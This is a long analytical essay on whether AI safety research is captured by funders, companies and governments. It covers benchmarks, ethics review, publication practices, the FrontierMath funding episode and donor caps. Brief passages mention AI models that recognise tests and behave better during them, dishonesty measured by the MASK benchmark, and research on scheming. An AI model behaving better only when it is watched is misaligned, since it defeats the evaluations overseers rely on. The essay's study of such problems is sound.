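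Research fashions are another sign of capture. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it is misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed it to more ordinary incentives, such as students' need for advisers and funders' need for recipients. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on the method in late 2025. This is some evidence that the field is not dogmatic about methods, though it could still be dogmatic about the problem they are meant to solve.

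### Whether longtermism narrows the agenda

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, think that it is. They work at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. The argument they object to multiplies a small probability by a vast number of future people. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10¹⁰ lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive. On this argument, no present injustice could matter as much, and a violation of someone's rights would hardly count.

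They make three further objections. The probabilities are personal guesses about something without precedent, so the calculation is less exact than it looks. Dangers with many interacting causes, such as the slow decay of democracy, get less attention than dangers that are easy to model, though they concede this needs more research. And a focus on extinction suits AI companies, because it doesn't threaten their current business model or their investors' returns.

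The first objection is sound, but the case for working on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The 1 per cent is a guess, though, and anyone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will reach a different conclusion. The objection about business interests applies to some safety research more than the rest. It fits poorly with a speed limit on AI development, which Tallinn supports, because that would cost companies a great deal.

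Coefficient's programme for founding new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. A funder can specialise in this way without being captured, just as a malaria charity can turn away cancer researchers. It would become capture if the people who set the priority stopped responding to evidence about how large the risk is. Berger writes that he was sceptical at first and changed his mind as AI progress repeatedly beat his expectations. He adds in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends in this way can also drive bubbles. His account shows that he responds to evidence of greater danger. It is harder to tell whether the field would respond as readily to evidence of less danger, and funders could make this easier to judge by stating in advance what results would lead them to cut their spending.

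### Metrics

Nobody can directly observe whether a future AI system will be safe, so organisations rely on substitutes such as test scores. This can lead to value capture, Nguyen's term for what happens when a simplified measure replaces the richer value it stood for.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They called the problem "safetywashing", meaning that a developer presents ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety. Their method had three steps:

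1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one ability score for each model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.
3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked the ability score.

Several safety tests tracked models' general ability very closely. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with ability. A company that built a larger model could therefore expect a better score without doing safety research. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, by contrast, more capable models were more dangerous.

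A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. People benefit from a truthful model, for example, even if it is truthful only because it is more capable. The study is relevant to where safety organisations should spend their money, since a problem that shrinks as models improve will probably get solved anyway.

Ren and others followed it in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. They first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted it as dishonest only if it contradicted that belief. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. In the same year, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, which is a problem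 even for a well-designed benchmark.

Another tempting way to measure success is by whether AI companies adopt an organisation's work. Researchers have good reason to want this, because a safety technique protects nobody if no developer uses it. But companies more readily adopt measures that demand little of them. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". That is practical advice for somebody who wants results this year, but an organisation that judged all its projects this way would drop any meant to slow companies down, without needing to change its stated mission.

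The number of graduates working in safety, which Berger cites for MATS, has a similar weakness, because a researcher who changes a company's plans and one who merely improves its product count equally as successes. Even the amount of money given away can become a target. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures "a proxy" for finding good opportunities and says it puts impact first when the two conflict. Its stated policy therefore doesn't treat the amount as the goal, but its decisions are better evidence of its priorities. One test is whether grantmakers still turn down proposals that look good in a year when they have a billion dollars to spend.

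### Governments

When Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. In March, *Wired* reported that the American AI Safety Institute's outside partners had received a new agreement. It no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and it included a request to work on "reducing ideological bias". In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

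The four checks for a renamed organisation give a mixed result.

| Check | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| People | Much the same staff at first; the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, later left to lead Resolution | The first director left in February 2025; Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, stayed as head of safety |
| Questions | Dropped bias and added crime; kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons; added the risks of foreign AI systems |
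| Methods | Still tests companies' models, mostly by voluntary agreement | Still tests companies' models, mostly by voluntary agreement |
| Money | Still public, with company and foundation money for a joint research fund | Still public |

Ministers changed the research questions directly, and more openly than any private funder in this field has. The American centre's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of what can follow. The evaluators reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, and that agents built on them were far more likely to follow malicious instructions. Even if these findings are all correct, a government that publicises the faults of foreign models more readily than those of domestic ones will mislead the public about which models are dangerous.

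An elected government is entitled to decide what its own institute studies, and the earlier agenda was a political choice too. Much of the safety research also continued after the word "safety" was dropped. In Britain, the institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, Manifund reports that two federal science agencies are working with the centre on a programme for university research into interpretability and control, with awards of about $1.5 million. Researchers seem to have continued their work using different words, as Frederick Osborn did.

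The institutes' weakest point may be staffing. According to The Next Web, Berger has said that both have struggled to keep their staff. Irving now runs an organisation that started with $160 million from Coefficient. If this continues, governments will increasingly rely on groups funded by philanthropists and companies for expertise, including for judging those companies.

### The argument that AI safety descends from eugenics

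The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more radical charge in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and the other outlooks share some of their hopes for a far better future. Gebru and Torres argue that these outlooks drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They also argue that people who want "safe AGI" belong to the same movement as people who want it quickly.

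| Premise | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| People with these outlooks launched the race to AGI | Several founders and early donors of AI companies and safety groups held them | That the outlooks matter more than profit, rivalry or curiosity |
| The outlooks descend from eugenics | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 | That later transhumanists, and effective altruists after them, inherited his aims |
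| Eugenicists' prejudices persist in the movement | Some prominent members have made racist remarks or rank people by IQ | That these attitudes influence which AI systems people build and which risks they study |
| Nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose | Evaluators can test only a small part of what a general system might do | That safety research on such systems mainly helps companies to escape accountability |

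Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test. The last premise supports that conclusion without any historical evidence, and safety researchers who doubt that anyone can make AGI safe already accept much of that premise.

The premise about descent is weaker, because shared ancestry does not show present influence. Modern human genetics and much of statistics descend from eugenics far more directly than AI safety does, yet Penrose used both against eugenics. To show influence, a critic has to identify a decision that people would have made differently without the inherited idea. Resta and Paul could do this for genetic counselling, but Gebru and Torres offer nothing as specific for safety research.

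Gebru and Torres also put people who oppose each other in one movement. Yudkowsky, a central figure in two of the seven outlooks, wants governments to stop the development of AGI. Gebru and Torres can reply that he spent years promoting the idea that AGI was possible and hugely important, and that some of its builders were listening. That is a fair point about how the race began, but it doesn't show that his present campaign serves eugenic ends.

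### Bostrom's email and apology

The best evidence that prejudice has survived concerns Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously. In 1996, as a student, he sent an email to a mailing list for extropians, a group of transhumanists, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email with an apology in January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material.

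Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views, then or now. He left the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups to people who knew more about it. He said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but noted that some ethicists use the word for parents' access to genetic screening, parts of which he favoured. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. According to Bostrom, an Oxford investigation later found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

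Critics thought the apology incomplete, and they were right that he needed no special expertise to say that heritability within groups does not explain the gaps between them. But an email that one influential person wrote as a student is not evidence of how safety organisations chose their research 27 years later.

More recent associations are harder to dismiss as youthful. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that people linked to scientific racism had spoken at events at a Berkeley venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. One of the events was a conference on prediction markets, and a host need not share its speakers' opinions. But Lightcone Commons now helps donors distribute tens of millions of dollars for AI safety, so it is reasonable to ask how its evaluators would treat an applicant who objected to such invitations.

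### Smarter children as a response to AI risk

Some people worried about AI propose raising human intelligence genetically. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote the necessary technology. He argues that humanity may not be clever enough to solve the alignment problem and that more exceptionally able people would improve its chances. GeneSmith, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, has made similar proposals, including editing many genes in embryos.

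The simplest method is to create several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted score. If the predicted scores of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of *s* points, the highest of ten will average about 1.54*s* above the mean. Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed in 2014 that *s* might reach 7.5, which gives a gain of 11.5 IQ points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available. Later scores predict somewhat better, but selection among ten embryos would still not turn an average family's child into a great mathematician, so these advocates hope for more powerful methods.

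Timing is a bigger obstacle. A child born in 2028 would be unlikely to do original research before 2050, but Coefficient's grantmakers are preparing for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. The plan makes sense only if governments first halt or greatly slow AI development, as Yudkowsky wants.

Benson-Tilsen denies that this is eugenics. He defends "genomic liberty", under which parents make their own choices and the state neither compels nor forbids them. This principle rules out anything like North Carolina's forced sterilisations.

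However, Hermann Muller's "germinal choice" was voluntary too, and he meant it to improve the population. Parents who screen embryos to spare a child a painful disease are thinking of that child, whereas an advocate who wants more brilliant people so that somebody can solve alignment is relying on families' free choices to achieve a goal for the population. Whether that counts as eugenics depends on whether the word covers voluntary programmes. The more practical worry is that if enough people came to believe humanity's survival depended on cleverer children, parents who preferred to leave things to chance might feel pressured not to.

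These ideas have some standing among funders. Benson-Tilsen is one of fifteen evaluators Lightcone Commons has confirmed, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for a round titled "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Even $4 million is about 0.2 per cent of the AI safety funding expected for the year. The round's title does not mention genetics, and the fund had announced no recipients by 1 November.

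## Ethics review and publication rules for AI safety research

Outside interests can influence which projects an AI safety organisation chooses and how it reports the results. Ethics review could expose the first kind of influence, and publication rules the second. AI researchers already have versions of both, though they designed them mainly for other purposes.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

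Many American review boards decline to look at AI research, because it often has no human participants and the boards may not weigh its long-range effects on society. In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to consider those effects. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) releases a grant only after the review is complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

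1. Applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explain how they will reduce them.
2. HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
3. At least two academics from different fields comment on each of these proposals and score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. If the panel is worried, the applicants answer its questions and revise their plans.
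5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI decides.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. One team wanted to detect stress in people at work. The researchers knew that employers might use the technology to monitor staff, but offered no concrete safeguard. After the panel objected, they promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published, which would inform other engineers but wouldn't stop employers from using the technology to monitor staff.

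Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for that figure. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, though six more expected to make changes later. Bernstein and his colleagues had no control group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few researchers had applied for the grants because of the review, so they may have thought more about ethics than most people.

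By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most common risks were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). One team realised that its program for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could help somebody design poisons. The team found existing guidance inadequate and asked for more help, so the reviewers developed their own framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. In Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, applicants for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 still had to include a one-page ethics statement. The review has clearly lasted, but these figures don't measure how much harm it has prevented.

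### Ethics rules at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so conference organisers can set rules for much of the field. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its good and bad effects on society. The official guidance was short. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed. In its own sample of 300 statements, authors differed in how positive, specific and certain they were about the consequences of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) compiles all 1,898 statements so that others can compare them by subject, country and type of employer.

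Authors wanted reviewers to accept their papers, so they had a reason to play down harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with grants. Funders' criteria focus on public benefit, so applicants gain little by mentioning risks.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist and recruited ethics reviewers to examine papers that the regular reviewers had flagged. That year it accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. NeurIPS still used a checklist in 2026, and it made rejected papers public only if their authors agreed. Outsiders therefore can't see how most rejected authors responded to ethical objections.

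The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for papers it did not accept. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tracked 446 of these papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that later appeared elsewhere. In 217 of them, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17 per cent), for instance by removing names from data or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection.

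The true effect may be larger, because the study would miss projects that researchers abandoned after a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken too, and authors were right to ignore those. But a reviewer who sees a finished paper can do little about how the researchers collected their data. One of the Stanford interviewees had this problem when the panel gave advice about data the team already had. Nishi and colleagues therefore want conferences to review plans before the work is done, and authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit.

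### Reviewing the choice of project

Stanford's panel and the conference reviewers examine how a project might affect people, but not why the researchers chose it. By the time Stanford's panel sees a proposal, HAI has already announced its preferred subjects, which in 2026 included education and scientific discovery, and picked the applicants it wants to fund. Conference reviewers see one paper at a time. Neither group reviews the questions an organisation leaves out of its research agenda, because nobody submits them.

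A review could ask about them. Suppose that Harbour, an invented nonprofit, wants $2 million to test whether AI coding agents obey their developer's instructions. An AI company will give Harbour early access to a model, and Harbour's main donor owns shares in the company. Stanford's panel would probably ask about misuse and approve the project. A review of the choice would put other questions to Harbour:

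- **What else could the same team do with the money?** Harbour names two alternatives. It could test whether agents obey harmful instructions from the developer itself, or check whether the company fully reports its agents' failures.
- **Why did Harbour reject these projects?** No donor showed interest in the first, and the company would not open its records for the second.
- **Who would gain or lose from each possible result?** The company could advertise a good score and fix the causes of a bad one before release. An incomplete failure record would embarrass it.
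- **What would make Harbour stop?** It would stop if agents' scores on the test turned out not to predict how they behave in ordinary use.
- **Would Harbour make the same choice if all three projects had money and access?** Two of its five researchers say no.

These answers show that a donor and a company narrowed the options, though they do not make the chosen project a bad one. The reviewers might suggest spending $100,000 on checking the company's failure reports against public records, which requires no access. They should include someone who doubts the field's priorities, such as a researcher on AI's present harms. Harbour should publish the reviewers' comments with its reply, but the reviewers should not be able to block the project, because they could then impose their own agenda.

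If three reviewers each spent two days on Harbour's case at $1,000 a day, the review would cost $6,000, or 0.3 per cent of the grant. A bigger problem is that an organisation can list weak alternatives to make its choice look good. Comparing answers across many organisations would help. If a dozen had dropped similar projects because no donor was interested, that would be evidence about donors that a review of a single project could not provide.

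Such a review might have improved Henry Goddard's research. A sceptical reviewer could have asked why he did not study more children like the girls who left "feebleminded" families and grew up normal, though one who shared his views on heredity probably would not have thought to ask.

### Publishing without peer review

Much AI safety research appears first, and sometimes only, on company websites, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or on preprint servers, which host papers before formal review. Researchers have good reasons for this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the leading models may have changed. Peer review in computer science is also unpaid and often poor, and one researcher interviewed by Nishi and colleagues compared it to a "coin flip". Some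 overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

Existing venues also suit AI safety research poorly. The organisers of the new Alignment Journal argue that traditional journals are slow and usually unfamiliar with the field's literature, while AI conferences favour short-term performance gains over long-term understanding. Forums offer quick and detailed discussion, but the quality varies, and only the most popular posts get much expert scrutiny.

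Publishing this way also cuts researchers off from people who could correct them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and "rediscover" existing methods. In 2023, David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in conventional venues, and a common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. For researchers to join the Alignment Forum, existing members must trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

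The outside criticism that Longino calls for is less likely in an insular forum. Formal peer review would not guarantee it, since eugenicists had their own journals.

### New journals and paid reviewers

The *Alignment Journal* is an attempt to combine speed with expert criticism. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. The organisers plan to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000, with more for thorough and early reviews. They expect reviewing to cost about $3,000 a paper, which would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce.

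A reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The journal's home page lists papers under review, and researchers, including critics, can nominate themselves to review them. But authors who cannot persuade the reviewers or editors to change a summary they dislike may withdraw the paper, so the harshest summaries might never be published.

The Alignment Journal's scope limits how much it can help prevent capture. Under its rules, the editors want more negative results, but they usually decline papers on governance and social effects, new benchmarks, and tests of AI models that add nothing to theory. Companies and governments have a lot at stake in those subjects. One of the journal's senior editors also leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. An adviser can act as ombudsman and hear complaints about editors, which is a sensible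 precaution if the ombudsman has no tie to the company concerned.

The Unjournal could cover some of what the *Alignment Journal* leaves out. It pays experts to evaluate research publicly but is not itself a journal (Reinstein, *Brief version of call*). In The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026), its staff considered a faster track for AI governance work and asked whether to take on more technical safety research. In a neighbouring field, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began taking papers year-round in October. Its organisers explained that a single annual deadline had forced them to choose reviewers who were available but did not always know the subject.

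The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the *Alignment Journal* and The Unjournal, and also many organisations whose work these two might review. Paid reviewers can still be honest about a paper's errors, but they have less reason to ask whether their funder should have supported the work.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not publish the problems, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent, a record. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's part in funding the benchmark became public only then, when Epoch added a line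 to its paper thanking the company for its support.

In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who worked on the benchmark had not known that OpenAI funded it. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside.

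| Who | What they knew before 20 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's managers and OpenAI | OpenAI was paying, owned the problems and could see solutions |
| Some of the mathematicians | An AI company was paying, but not which one |
| Other mathematicians and the public | Nothing about a company's involvement |

Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling every mathematician that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had told only some of them and should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

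Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had a set of problems OpenAI had never seen, which Epoch could use to verify results. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was genuine. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The lower score does not prove that the first one was wrong, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test and Epoch had changed the set of problems tested.

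OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Critics pointed out that the company could keep this promise and still benefit, by testing many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best. Suppose it tested ten versions on 250 problems, and each version had a 20 per cent chance of solving any one of them. The best of the ten would typically score about 24 per cent by luck alone. Critics worried more that the company would also learn which changes to its models worked. Some mathematicians may have thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, without realising that they were also helping a company to build it. Another commenter replied that informing the public about AI's abilities was probably worth speeding up AI development somewhat.

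This is not strong evidence that OpenAI set Epoch's agenda. Epoch says it approached several possible funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had already paid for a pilot. But OpenAI then commissioned even harder problems, so its money did help determine which ideas Epoch developed further.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information. OpenAI kept its ownership of the problems. Epoch also publishes its grants in *Our funding*. Those from Coefficient Giving since 2022 total about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Such a list would have revealed OpenAI's payment but not its access to the solutions, so organisations also need to publish the terms of their contracts with sponsors. Declarations of interest did not seem to make medical reviewers more sceptical, but a mathematician who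 knew about OpenAI's involvement could have refused to contribute.

### Registering evaluations in advance

Harbour could also publish its plan before testing the company's model. The plan would state which versions it will test, how many times, what counts as disobedience and what score would be reassuring. This is preregistration, the first step in psychology's registered reports. Readers could then tell if a researcher had moved the threshold after seeing the results, or had run hundreds of conversations and reported only the most alarming. To stop the company from preparing its model for the test, Harbour could deposit the exact questions with a third party and release them afterwards.

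Registration might delay Harbour by a few weeks, which matters if a new model is due next month. Registration is also a poor fit for exploratory work, since researchers looking for unknown dangers can't list them in advance. They can still explore, provided they label the results as exploratory and test them again on fresh cases. Registration would not show why Harbour chose to study obedience.

A public register would also make unpublished results visible. People accuse AI companies of publicising their successes, and safety researchers of publicising the most frightening failures. Suppose 20 teams test a harmless model for scheming, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team gets a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only teams that get false alarms publish, readers may see one worrying paper and never learn of the 19 reassuring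 results.

Null results also need careful wording. If an agent behaves well in all 300 trials of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail about 10,000 times. Researchers who publish null results should therefore report how large a failure rate their test could have missed, and companies should not advertise such results as proof of safety. The main drawback is the time it takes to write up and review work that may interest few readers.

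### Joint studies by opponents

Harbour could design its test with a researcher who expects the opposite result. They would agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean, so that neither could easily explain away an unwelcome one. Summerfield and his colleagues, who criticised research on scheming, would be natural partners for the researchers who did it.

Such work is slow, and agreement is unlikely. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 22 people who disagreed about AI and had worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They identified possible events before 2030 that should change their minds, but expected one of the best of these to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Identifying these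 events was still useful, because outsiders can now check whether each side responds to them as it said it would.

Opponents can also share an assumption that neither thinks to test. A joint study by Karl Pearson and Charles Davenport might have produced much better pedigrees, but both men would still have wanted eugenics. Harbour's partner should therefore disagree with Harbour about whether the question matters as well as about the likely answer.

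### Companies' control over papers

Companies that pay researchers or give them access to models often want to read papers before publication. Some of their reasons are legitimate, since a paper may reveal a trade secret or a security flaw that criminals could use. But a company can also use the review to protect its image. A former OpenAI employee described its process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team reportedly concerned appearances rather than scientific quality. A former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. If these anonymous accounts are right, readers could not detect the bias from the published papers.

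A better contract would give the company a fixed period, say 30 days, to ask for the removal of trade secrets or to repair a security flaw. The company could not change the conclusions or delay the paper again. The researchers would publish the terms and note where they had removed something, which would expose a company that tried to suppress an unwelcome result. Some companies would probably refuse to show their models to researchers on these terms, and outsiders would then know less about those models.

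Such a contract would not help researchers who avoid a subject because they expect trouble. It would also fail if the company withdrew Harbour's access halfway through the tests. But if Harbour had registered its plan beforehand, anyone could see that it had started a study and ask what became of it.

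## Funding, membership and governance rules for AI safety organisations

A research group can insist on a fair contract with an AI company only if it can do without the company's goodwill. Whether it can depends on who funds it, who works for it and who can overrule its leaders.

### Money from AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free use of their models. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction. An earlier rule seems to have been looser, since a fundraising post by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, mentioned an exception for employees who were not senior decision-makers, with such gifts kept below half of METR's funding.

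The ban could cost METR a lot of money, since Anthropic's employees may soon be among the field's largest donors, and METR has to compete with companies like Anthropic for staff. So far METR has managed without their donations. It received about $17 million of the money announced in its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months of 2026. A new evaluator without METR's reputation might have to accept company money or close.

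The ban on gifts from employees does not mention investors. METR's supporters include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that has bought Anthropic shares, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but its list of supporters gives no amounts. Its confidentiality policy also allows it to restrict some information about funding (METR, 2026). Epoch AI publishes the size of its grants and lists work it has done for Anthropic and xAI. Readers need amounts as well as names to judge whether losing one donor could force an organisation to close.

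Apollo Research, another evaluator, instead asks AI companies to pay the market rate for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but they do not remove Apollo's wish to be hired again.

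Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in which they instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself. But AI companies could pay into a similar pool, and evaluators such as Apollo could then earn a market rate without depending on any client to choose them.

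### A cap on any one donor's share

An organisation that refuses company money may still depend on a single foundation. It could adopt a rule that no donor may supply more than 30 per cent of its income. Suppose Harbour, the invented nonprofit from the discussion of ethics review, raises $5 million a year, of which $4 million (80 per cent) comes from one foundation. If the other donors give *R* and the cap is *c*, the most the foundation may give is

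*cR* / (1 − *c*)

With *R* at $1 million and a cap of 30 per cent, that comes to about $430,000. Harbour's income would fall from $5 million to $1.43 million, and it would have to dismiss most of the staff whose independence the cap is meant to protect. To keep its budget, it would need $3.5 million from other donors, three and a half times what they give now.

Harbour would do better to lower the cap by ten points a year. In the table, Harbour's other donors give 30 per cent more each year, which is optimistic but possible in a growing field.

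| Year | Other donors ($ million) | Cap | Most the foundation may give ($ million) | Total income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 70% | 3.03 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 60% | 2.54 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 50% | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 40% | 1.90 | 4.76 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 30% | 1.59 | 5.30 |

Income now falls by about 15 per cent at worst, but Harbour stays mostly dependent on the foundation for two more years. A reserve would protect it sooner. With $4 million saved, Harbour could operate unchanged for a year without the foundation's money while it looked for other donors.

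The whole field could not adopt the cap this quickly. Coefficient Giving will supply roughly 54 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2026. If every organisation imposed a 30 per cent cap at once and no other donor gave more, the field would lose at least a third of its money. An organisation could also meet the cap with donors who are not independent of one another. Harbour, for example, could have four funders who all take the same person's advice or pass on the same person's money.

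### How funders choose

In 2025 a critic who had spent years refereeing public grants for homelessness services complained that the largest AI safety funders judged most policy applications without written scoring criteria. For the homelessness grants, independent judges had scored applications against a published rubric. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points, for example, for providing as many flats as it had promised. The organisers published the scores, so applicants could see why they had lost. The critic sent a draft of the complaint to the five largest institutional funders. Several people replied with corrections, none of which, in the critic's view, affected the main point.

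Funders can reasonably reply that nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, so a rubric for AI policy would have to award points for substitutes such as citations or meetings with legislators. Applicants would then work for the points, a problem Nguyen calls value capture. Judges using the same rubric may also disagree. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 medical research applications using the US National Institutes of Health's scoring system. Reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer to each other than their scores for different applications.

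The critic would still let grantmakers override a score they disagreed with, as long as they explained why in writing. These explanations would be useful even without the points, because someone could later check whether most of the exceptions had favoured one research agenda.

Some funders use a lottery to decide between close proposals. Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots when its reviewers cannot separate proposals near the cut-off. An AI safety funder with 100 applications and money for 20 could fund the ten best, reject the 50 worst and draw the other ten grants from the remaining 40. Reviewers' slight preference for one agenda would then not affect which of those 40 got money, so it could not build up over repeated rounds. The draw would also allow a fair comparison between winners and losers. If the 30 applicants who lost the draw found money elsewhere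 and did just as well as the ten winners, the funder would learn that ranking the 40 more finely would have added little. But reviewers would still decide which proposals entered the draw, so it would not help a proposal they all considered absurd.

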